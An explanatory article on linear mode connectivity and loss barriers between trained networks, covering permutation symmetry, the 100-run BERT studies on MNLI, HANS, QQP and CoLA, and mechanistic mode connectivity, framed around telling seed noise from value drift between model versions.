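# Clustered outcomes across training runs, linear mode connectivity, and the detection of value drift between AI models

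## What does it mean for two trained models to be linearly connected?

Two trained neural networks of the same design are linearly connected if averaging their weights, in any proportion, gives a network that does the task about as well as they do. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Researchers developed the idea between 2018 and 2022, while asking whether repeated training by one method keeps arriving at the same solution. The question matters to anyone who audits AI systems, because developers replace their models often. When a new model behaves differently from the old one, an auditor has to work out how much of the difference came from a change in training and how much from chance.

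### How two runs come apart

A neural network is a calculation that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, and large language models have billions. Training sets their values through a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A program feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

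The loss measures a network's error. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, averaged over many examples. A network that always put 67 percent on the right answer would have a loss of 0.40, and one that always put 100 percent on it would have a loss of zero.

Models today are often trained in two stages. Pretraining produces a general-purpose model from a very large dataset, and fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

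A recipe is the architecture, data and settings that a developer fixes before training. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and yields one model. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, determines whatever the recipe leaves open. In training from scratch, the seed sets the initial weights, the order of the examples and often how images are randomly cropped and flipped. In fine-tuning, the seed determines less. When Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained language model many times for *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, the seed set only the starting weights of a small new output layer and the order of the examples.

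Even that is enough to give two runs different weights. The first batch differs, so the first update differs too. The second update then starts from different weights, and the gap can grow.

Separately trained networks can differ in ways that their overall accuracy hardly shows. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained ResNet-20 from three random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 91.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Individual answers vary much more. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, compared the test images that separately trained networks got wrong. For the stronger designs, the overlap between two networks' errors was never above 70 percent.

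Those examples were all in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data systematically. If a developer trains a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, new film reviews are in-distribution and reviews of kitchen equipment are out-of-distribution. Training pushes every run towards low loss on film reviews but doesn't directly constrain how the network classifies reviews of kitchen equipment, so the runs can differ more there.

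### The line between two models

If a network had only two weights, each setting of them would be a point on a map, and the loss at that setting would be the height of the ground. This is the loss surface, and training is roughly a walk downhill on it. A real network has one dimension per weight, so nobody can draw its surface, but the loss along any chosen path is easy to compute. The surface also depends on which examples go into the loss, so the ground between two models can be flat on in-distribution data but have a hill on out-of-distribution data.

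The simplest path between two models is the straight line. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the full lists of weights of models A and B. Interpolation mixes the lists, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the mixture is model A, at $\alpha = 0$ it is model B, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every weight is halfway between its values in A and B. The experimenter loads the mixed weights into the network and measures the loss without further training. Frankle and colleagues did this at 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$.

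The loss barrier is how far the loss on this path rises above the line joining the two models' own losses. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, write it as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a loss of 0.40 and model B a loss of 0.44.

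| $\alpha$ | Loss of the mixed model | Height of the line joining the two losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model B) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 1 (model A) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The barrier is the largest difference, 0.33, which occurs at the midpoint. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak usually falls there in practice.

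Some authors subtract the plain average of the two models' losses instead of the sloping line. In the example this changes nothing, since both methods subtract 0.42 at the midpoint. The choice can matter when the models' losses differ. If the loss changed linearly from 0.44 at one model to 0.40 at the other, the formula above would give a barrier of zero, but subtracting the plain average would give 0.02, because the worse model's own loss is 0.02 above the average.

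In this literature, a mode is a trained setting of the weights with low loss. Two modes are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. The cutoff is a convention; Frankle and colleagues, who tracked the error rate instead of the loss, treated any rise under 2 percent as no barrier. A basin is a region of weight space where trained models are linearly connected to one another.

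### From curved paths to shared basins

Before 2018, researchers usually pictured each trained network at the bottom of its own valley, surrounded by higher loss. Measurements along straight lines between networks seemed to confirm this. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports the test error along the straight line between the weights of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For VGG-16, the error reached 90 percent at the midpoint, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two other designs, it peaked at 80 and 66 percent.

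The same group then tried a bent path, connecting the two networks through a third set of weights that they trained to lower the loss at random points along the path. With one bend, training loss and test error stayed almost constant from one network to the other. Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing with a method from molecular physics, which starts with a chain of networks on the straight line between the two and moves them toward lower loss. They concluded that trained networks lie on one connected sheet of low loss, not in separate valleys. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extends such paths to an image generator and a model that matches pictures with captions.

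If a curved path joins almost any two trained networks, finding one between two particular runs is little evidence about whether they found the same solution. A straight line is a stricter test, which only some pairs pass.

Frankle and colleagues named this stricter property linear mode connectivity. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different order of examples and different random changes to the images. When the copies split at the very start, with identical weights, every network they tested except a small one for recognizing digits had a barrier, and error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3 percent of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of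 labelled photographs. A run's basin may be settled earlier or later in other kinds of training.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share a long stretch of training, so one would expect them to be connected too. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this with image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet twice on each of several tasks, including classifying photographs, rough sketches and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from scratch on the same tasks had clear barriers, even when both runs began from the same random weights.

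Other measurements also showed that fine-tuned models were more alike than models trained from scratch. On the photographs, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 193, compared with 815 for two models trained from scratch, although the gap was much smaller on the X-rays (200 compared with 255). Two fine-tuned models also made more of the same mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues said the fine-tuned models were in the same basin, a term they complained that others used loosely. They defined a basin as a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, where the loss is nearly constant inside and higher just outside.

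### Reordering neurons

The barriers between networks trained from scratch still needed an explanation. They exist partly because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

Two models can behave identically and do their task perfectly, yet still have a barrier between them. For example, a network might take one number as input and have two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network outputs the sum of the two. In model A, the first neuron has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the network outputs the absolute value of its input. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with weights −1 and 1, so it gives the same output as A for every input. Averaging the two models gives both neurons a weight of 0,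 and the resulting network always outputs 0.

This freedom to reorder neurons, as long as their connections move with them, is called permutation symmetry. A layer of three neurons has 6 possible orders, a layer of ten has over three million, and the numbers multiply across layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50 at $10^{55109}$. Two runs from different random starts have almost no chance of ending up with their neurons in matching orders.

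Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this accounts for the barriers, and that the networks SGD finds will probably have no barrier between them once their neurons are in the right order. *REPAIR* (2022) specifies that the conjecture covers sufficiently wide networks (those with enough neurons in each layer) and that it holds with high probability rather than for every run.

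Ainsworth and colleagues gave the conjecture its strongest support. They devised three ways to find a good order for the units. The fastest compares the two networks' weights and reorders one layer at a time until nothing improves. On widened ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell to zero. On ImageNet it fell by 67 percent, which still left a substantial barrier, and at ordinary width the CIFAR-10 networks stayed disconnected. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because SGD did not produce the pair, but it shows that the single basin results from training and not from the architecture.

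Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results for narrow networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports that barriers vanish in wide networks and persist in narrow ones, and takes this persistence as a sign that the narrow solutions really are different. Ainsworth and colleagues were rightly more cautious. Finding the best order is computationally intractable, so every practical method is an approximation, and a failed search cannot prove that no suitable order exists.

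Later work suggests that width itself accounts for some of the connectivity that earlier papers attributed to reordering units. Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks without reordering and got accuracy close to that of the originals. Averaging had made the networks' probabilities badly scaled, which raises the loss even where the predicted labels stay the same. After they corrected the scale, the barrier for a ResNet-20 widened 32 times was 0.087 without reordering and 0.173 with it. Kiss and colleagues date the first demonstration of linear connectivity between separately trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, to 2025. It required a broader family of symmetries than reordering.

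### What researchers expected by 2022

Fine-tuned models connect much more readily than models trained from scratch. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) attributes this partly to the order of their neurons, which is the same at the start because the models come from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning mostly leaves that order alone. In the example above, both runs would begin with the first neuron handling positive numbers, and fine-tuning would be unlikely to change that.

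By 2022, researchers commonly expected fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model to land in the same basin. Almost all the evidence came from image classifiers. Neyshabur and colleagues had warned that transfer to text tasks is different in character and left it out of their study. Juneja and colleagues tested text classifiers built on the language model BERT and found separate clusters.

To interpret a difference between a model and its successor, a developer needs to know how much results vary between training runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses 92 percent of a set of dangerous requests and its successor refuses 88 percent. The drop could be drift, a change in the model's values or dispositions relative to its predecessor, or it could be chance. If the developer repeated the old recipe with twenty new seeds and got refusal rates from 86 to 94 percent, a four-point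 gap would be unremarkable. The noise floor is the size of difference that chance alone produces under an unchanged recipe, and the developer can't interpret the drop without an estimate of it.

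## What was found when 100 identically trained models were compared?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one language model 100 times in the same way. The resulting models scored almost the same on an ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent on simple sentences about who did what to whom. Three years later, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the same models and found two clusters with loss barriers between them.

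Both studies used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. It has a little over 100 million weights, far fewer than current language models, and it sorts text into categories instead of writing it.

### The task and the diagnostic set

The 100 models learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The training data came from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

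A model can do well on MNLI without working out what the sentences mean if it relies on heuristics, simple rules that work on most training examples and fail on others. One heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by adding a second rule about words like "not" and keeping the first. Training therefore does very little to discourage the heuristic.

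To find out which models rely on such rules, researchers use a diagnostic set, a collection of test examples built so that a model relying on a particular heuristic gets them wrong. The same three authors built one called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets three heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
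- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of words inside it.

For each heuristic, half the pairs fit the rule and half break it. A model that follows the rule scores close to 100 percent on the first half and close to zero on the second, while random guessing gives 50 percent on both. All the HANS scores below are for the pairs that break the rule. The task isn't too hard for people, since three linguists averaged 97 percent on a sample of HANS and crowd workers averaged 76 percent.

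The first HANS study tested a single fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". With only one run, nobody could tell whether the training procedure or the random seed was responsible.

### One hundred runs of one recipe

The runs in the 100-model study all started from the same pretrained weights, went through the MNLI training data three times, and differed only in their seed.

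On 9,815 MNLI sentence pairs held back from training, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 sentence pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

On HANS they were much further apart, although only on some kinds of sentence.

| HANS pairs that break the heuristic | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
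|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Lexical overlap: premise contains a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Lexical overlap: passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence, all types | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, all types | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Constituent: clause after a word like "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 |

The 0 percent from the first study was the bottom of a wide range. Scores on passive sentences, by contrast, hardly varied, because all 100 runs failed on them. An evaluator who saw only the passive items would have concluded that the seed made no difference.

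McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many low points that training could equally well reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. They also guessed that models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this guess, attributing 73.6 percent of the variance in one experiment to the pretraining seed.

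Newer work with BERT still finds a wide spread on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.61 ± 0.19 percent on MNLI and 9.53 ± 9.78 percent on the lexical-overlap items. But the exact figures depend on how the model is fine-tuned. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning for more than ten passes through the data, instead of three, improves HANS scores significantly.

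Similar variation exists inside a single model. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, took one BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and removed about half of its components in 12 different ways. All 12 reduced models scored within about 3 percentage points of the original on MNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs with a clause after "if" ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent.

These results don't show that the runs fall into groups, because scores between 5 and 55 percent could be spread smoothly, with most models near the middle. To look for groups, Juneja and colleagues examined the models' weights instead of their answers.

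### Measuring every pair

Juneja and colleagues began with the five models that did best on HANS lexical overlap and the five that did worst, and measured the MNLI loss along the line between pairs of these models. The loss stayed low between two of the best models and between two of the worst, but it rose between one of the best and one of the worst.

Ten models picked from the extremes can't show whether the other 90 also divide in two, so the researchers then measured all 4,950 pairs. For each pair, they measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along the line between the two models, always on the same 512 randomly chosen examples. This took 114 hours of GPU time for each set of 100 models. When they repeated the MNLI measurements with only 256 examples, each model stayed in its original cluster.

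They then needed one number for each pair. The loss barrier, the obvious choice, can miss a hill in the middle of the line because it compares the mixtures only with the two models at the ends. In an invented example, the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.40, 0.34, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.40. The barrier is zero because no mixture has a higher loss than the models at the ends, but the loss at the third point is 0.05 higher than at the second and fourth.

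The convexity gap picks up that rise. It is the largest loss barrier on any segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1} B\big(\gamma\theta_A+(1-\gamma)\theta_B,\;\beta\theta_A+(1-\beta)\theta_B\big)$$

Here $B$ is the loss barrier defined earlier, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ mark the ends of the segment. In the example the convexity gap is 0.05. Such dips also occurred on MNLI, where mixing two models from the same cluster often lowered the loss. This is probably why the convexity gap gave clearer clusters than the barrier did.

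The convexity gap also fits the researchers' definition of a basin, which covers mixtures of any number of models. In their definition, a region is a basin with tolerance $\epsilon$ if no mixture of models in it has a loss more than $\epsilon$ above the weighted average of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\theta_k\Big)\le \epsilon+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

where the proportions $\alpha_k$ are positive or zero and add up to one. Any two models in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most $\epsilon$. The reverse doesn't hold, since three models can be connected in pairs and still have a hill in the middle of the triangle they form. The researchers plotted the loss across some of these triangles and did find small hills among models of the same kind, with a much larger one where the triangle mixed the two kinds. A cluster based on pairs is therefore only an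 approximation to a basin.

### Sorting the models into clusters

Spectral clustering divided the models into groups based on the 4,950 gaps. This method treats the models as points in a network and links two models strongly if the gap between them is small. It then uses the link strengths to calculate a few coordinates for each model that place strongly linked models close together. These coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. A standard grouping algorithm then divides the models according to their coordinates.

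The algorithm produces as many groups as the analyst requests, so getting two groups proves little. The online demonstration *spectral clustering* describes a common check, which uses a list of numbers called the matrix's eigenvalues. The count of eigenvalues near zero is roughly the number of well-separated groups. If the eigenvalues don't clearly jump in value after those, the data don't divide cleanly. Juneja and colleagues relied mainly on a heat map of the gaps, which showed blocks of connected models.

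The clustering did not use HANS scores, so the researchers could test it against them. They measured each model's position as its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other, and compared this with its accuracy on lexical overlap. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.67 using the convexity gap and 0.49 using barrier height. Based on the squares of these figures, the convexity gap accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in HANS scores and barrier height for about 24 percent.

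They also tried sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Some researchers expect models in flatter parts of the loss surface to generalize better, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. The straight-line distance between two models' weights, however, produced strong clusters that also predicted HANS scores.

Convexity gaps measured on the training data also predicted HANS scores, so the method doesn't need a separate test set. The researchers used the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to look for a reordering of neurons that would remove the barriers. The best match they found was the existing order, but the search may have missed a better one.

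### The same method on two other tasks

For their second task, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The model has to decide whether the two questions in a pair ask the same thing. Word overlap is a tempting heuristic here too, because two QQP questions with exactly the same words are paraphrases 80 percent of the time, as Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found in *PAWS*.

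PAWS is a diagnostic set that tests for that heuristic. A program swapped words within real sentences to make pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and five people judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. A BERT model trained on QQP classified 90.5 percent of ordinary QQP pairs correctly, but only 33.5 percent of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

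The third task used the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced this collection of example sentences from the linguistics literature. A model has to decide whether each sentence is acceptable English. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, but "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. The training sentences come from 17 publications, and the out-of-distribution test uses sentences from six others. The test measures whether a model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar grammatical constructions. It is a diagnostic set only in a loose sense, because nobody designed it to make a particular heuristic fail.

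The table gives the average score in each cluster, with the standard deviation in brackets. QQP uses F1, which combines the share of the pairs a model calls paraphrases that really are paraphrases and the share of the real paraphrases it finds. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 for no relationship. Linguistics students averaged about 0.70 on both CoLA tests together.

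| Task and test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | Accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| MNLI, HANS lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP, in-distribution | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP, PAWS | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, in-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
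| CoLA, out-of-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

The MNLI result is the strongest. The clusters of 88 and 12 models differ by half a percentage point on the ordinary test and by more than 20 points on lexical overlap. The best of the 12 scored about 16 percent on lexical overlap, roughly half the average of the 88. Even so, the larger cluster varies so much that some of its models probably did no better.

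On QQP the clusters are clear in the weights, but the difference in behaviour is small. Their average F1 scores on PAWS are about one point apart, and the best model in the smaller cluster nearly matches the average of the larger one. Both averages are poor. Labelling every pair a paraphrase would give an F1 of 0.48 if 31.3 percent of the test pairs were paraphrases, as in the Quora part of PAWS as a whole. At 28 percent, it would give 0.44, still level with the better cluster's average.

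The ordinary QQP test separates the two clusters better than PAWS does. The gap between them is only 0.007, but scores within the larger cluster vary so little that this is seven standard deviations, compared with 2.4 on PAWS. The method may explain part of this separation, because the researchers used the same validation data to measure the convexity gaps and the in-distribution scores. They acknowledged that word overlap may be the wrong description of how the QQP clusters differ. The QQP result does show that a barrier can separate groups of models whose scores on the chosen diagnostic set are almost the same.

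CoLA offers the least evidence. Of 48 models, 47 were connected to one another and one was not. That model had the best out-of-distribution score, 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the rest, but its in-distribution score was ordinary. If connectivity were unrelated to performance, the disconnected model would still have a 1 in 48 chance of scoring best and a 1 in 24 chance of scoring either best or worst. The researchers had switched to different training software for CoLA because the new software produced more pronounced barriers. They thought chance probably decides whether a set of CoLA runs contains a second cluster.

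### How well the "generalizing" models generalize

Juneja and colleagues call models that score well on a diagnostic set "generalizing" and models that score badly "heuristic". These terms are relative, since even the 88 "generalizing" MNLI models get about 70 percent of the lexical-overlap items wrong, which is worse than guessing. They still follow the heuristic most of the time, though less often than the other 12.

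The order also reverses on the constituent items in HANS. Models that do well on them tend to belong to the smaller cluster, which does badly on lexical overlap. The researchers argue that a model has to recognize a clause before it can wrongly assume that the clause is true. On this view, the 88 models have learned some grammar but misuse it, while the 12 treat a sentence more like an unordered collection of words and so avoid that mistake. The researchers therefore also call the clusters "syntax-aware" and "syntax-unaware". These names fit the MNLI results better, although it is open to dispute whether the clusters reflect different strategies at all.

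The boundary between the clusters is also gradual. "Generalizing" models near the edge of their cluster behave a little more like the "heuristic" models than models at the centre do. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters on MNLI.

Anyone using clusters to screen models would also have to decide in advance which behaviour matters. On MNLI, a developer worried about lexical overlap would reject the 12 models in the smaller cluster, while a developer worried about constituents would tend to prefer them. Being in the minority doesn't reliably mark a model as worse, since the one model that stood apart on CoLA was the best of the 48.

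## Does a loss barrier show that two models solve a task differently?

If two models come from the same pretrained network, a loss barrier between them is fairly good evidence that they solve the task differently, although it doesn't show what the difference is. The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence that they solve it the same way. For models trained from separate random starts, a barrier is little evidence of a difference, because their neurons may just be in different orders.

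Juneja and colleagues linked loss barriers to behaviour in text classifiers. At about the same time, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues did the same for image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). They planted a shortcut in the training images, so they knew which models were trained on data where using it helped. They also precisely defined what it means for two models to solve a task differently.

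### Comparing models by what they ignore

A classifier might recognize boats by their shape or by the water around them. Both methods work on ordinary photographs, but a model that relies on water will fail if someone replaces the water with a street. Lubana and colleagues therefore compare models by which changes to the input don't affect their predictions.

They treat each input as the product of separate attributes, such as shape and background. An intervention gives one attribute a random new value and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to that intervention if its average loss stays the same. Its invariances form the set

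$$\mathcal{I}(\theta)=\{\,i:\ \mathbb{E}_a\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_{i\to a})=\mathcal{L}(\theta;D)\,\}$$

where $D$ is the original dataset and $D_{i\to a}$ is the same dataset with attribute $i$ changed to a random value $a$. Two models are mechanistically similar if $\mathcal{I}(\theta_A)=\mathcal{I}(\theta_B)$. "Mechanism" here means the attributes that affect a model's answers, whatever calculations go on inside it.

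Whether two models count as similar depends on which attributes the researcher lists. Two models may be similar with respect to shape and background but differ on an attribute that nobody tested, such as lighting.

The definition is also all or nothing, which makes it awkward to apply to the BERT models, whose clusters differ in degree. The two MNLI clusters averaged 30 and 10 percent on the lexical-overlap items in HANS, so word overlap misleads both. Since neither is invariant to word overlap, the definition would class them as similar on this attribute.

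### Planting a shortcut in the images

For their main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a 3×3-pixel box to the photographs in CIFAR-10, and the box's position indicated the correct class. Networks tend to learn the easiest cue available, so a network trained on these images learned to rely on the box.

Researchers compared a network trained on photographs with boxes added to one trained on the same photographs without boxes. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy and had no effect on the second's. The straight line between the two networks' weights had a loss barrier, which remained after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. A curved path avoided the barrier, but the models along it responded differently to the altered images.

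This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two networks were trained separately. Ainsworth and colleagues found that separately trained CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width keep a barrier after reordering even when both learn from the same plain photographs, so the barrier here might have appeared without the boxes.

A second experiment avoids that problem by starting from one network, trained on photographs with boxes. The researchers fine-tuned it on photographs without boxes and compared the two versions. With small or medium weight updates, there was no barrier between them, and the fine-tuned network still followed the box whenever one was present. With large updates, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

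When every image in the original training set had a box, however, even small updates produced a barrier and a change in behaviour. Lubana and colleagues think this network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

In these results, barriers and changes of mechanism occur together. To test whether a barrier could cause a change of mechanism, the researchers created one on purpose. They fine-tuned box-trained networks on 2,500 clean images and added two terms to the loss. The barrier term pushed the loss towards 1 at random points on the line between the old and new networks. The matching term penalised differences between the network's internal responses to each class with and without boxes.

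The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks whose original training set had boxes on 80 percent of its images. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Photograph swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium updates | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Both extra terms | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
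| Matching term only | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| Barrier term only | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

In the last column, the box indicates the original class but the photograph shows something else, so a high score means that the network follows the box. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box 64 percent of the time. The barrier term alone reduced this to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that a barrier and a change of mechanism are connected, because the researchers imposed the barrier and the behaviour changed.

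The new mechanism isn't always better, though. In another dataset, each photograph came with a picture of a clothing item that revealed its class. The barrier term alone produced a network that scored 71 percent without this clue and 20 percent with it, apparently because the network had learned to avoid whichever class the clue indicated.

### The conjecture and the theorem

Lubana and colleagues write in their abstract that they "demonstrate" that a lack of linear connectivity implies different mechanisms. In the body of the paper, the same claim is a conjecture. They also prove a theorem, but it runs in the opposite direction:

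- **Conjecture:** if no straight low-loss line joins two trained models, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, the models have different mechanisms.
- **Theorem:** if two models rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons will give them a straight low-loss line.

Complexity here is roughly the number of boundaries a network must draw to separate the classes using an attribute. It needs one boundary if the attribute is positive for one class and negative for the other, and several if the attribute's values fall in bands that alternate between the classes.

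The proof applies to networks that average the outputs of a single layer of neurons, and it assumes that both models fit the training data perfectly. If the loss stays at zero along the line between the models, the output for each training example can't change along that line either. This is possible only if each neuron is active for the same examples in both models. But neurons that read a banded attribute are active for different examples from neurons that read a simple one, so the loss must rise above zero somewhere between the two models.

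This theorem does not verify the conjecture in a simple case, although the researchers present it that way. It shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, but leaves open whether a barrier can also arise between models with the same mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the researchers' original claim as a conjecture, while *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) presents it as an experimental result.

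A small example shows why the conjecture can't be true of every possible pair of models. Take a network of the kind used earlier to explain reordering, which adds up the outputs of its neurons, but give it four neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Halfway mixture | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |

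Models A and B both output the absolute value of any input. For an input of 3, model A gets 3 from one neuron, while model B gets 1 from each of three neurons. Since the models agree on every input, no intervention could tell them apart. But averaging their weights produces a model that outputs 2 instead of 3. Reordering the neurons before averaging can't reduce this error, because model A has one positive weight and model B has three.

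The conjecture concerns models that SGD finds, so this pair doesn't refute it. But the pair does mean that the conjecture is a claim about what training tends to produce, which only experiments can support.

In some experiments, a loss barrier does show that two models solve a task differently. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 neurons on artificial data containing a simple attribute and a banded one. Two networks that relied on the banded attribute had no barrier between them after their neurons were reordered, even though they came from different seeds. Networks that relied on different attributes still had a barrier between them after reordering.

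*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests on 18 language models, each trained twice on the same behaviour with different seeds. At the worst point tested on the line between the two versions' weights, the interpolated model kept a median of 98 percent of the gain from training.

The researchers also taught 11 of the models to answer in French, German or Spanish by two methods. One method used translated answers as examples, and the other trained the model to act as if it had received a particular instruction. There was no loss barrier between the two versions in any of the 33 cases. This fits the conjecture, since the versions behaved alike. But the scores covered only the targeted behaviour, so the versions may have differed in other ways.

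### Connected models that behave differently

The theorem gives some support to the idea that connected models share a mechanism, as do the fine-tuned networks that had no barrier and kept relying on the box. But Lubana and colleagues state that connected models can have different mechanisms, and a linear model shows how this can happen.

Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal in training, and its task is to output their shared value. Model A uses only the first input, with weights (1, 0), and model B uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Any weighted average of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), is also correct on every training example, so there is no loss barrier between them. If the inputs later become 5 and 0, model A outputs 5 and model B outputs 0.

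Lubana and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in practice, because training would pick up all the equally simple clues at once. The example fits their argument, since gradient descent starting from weights of zero would end at (0.5, 0.5). The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, where the pretrained network may make some clues easier to use than others.

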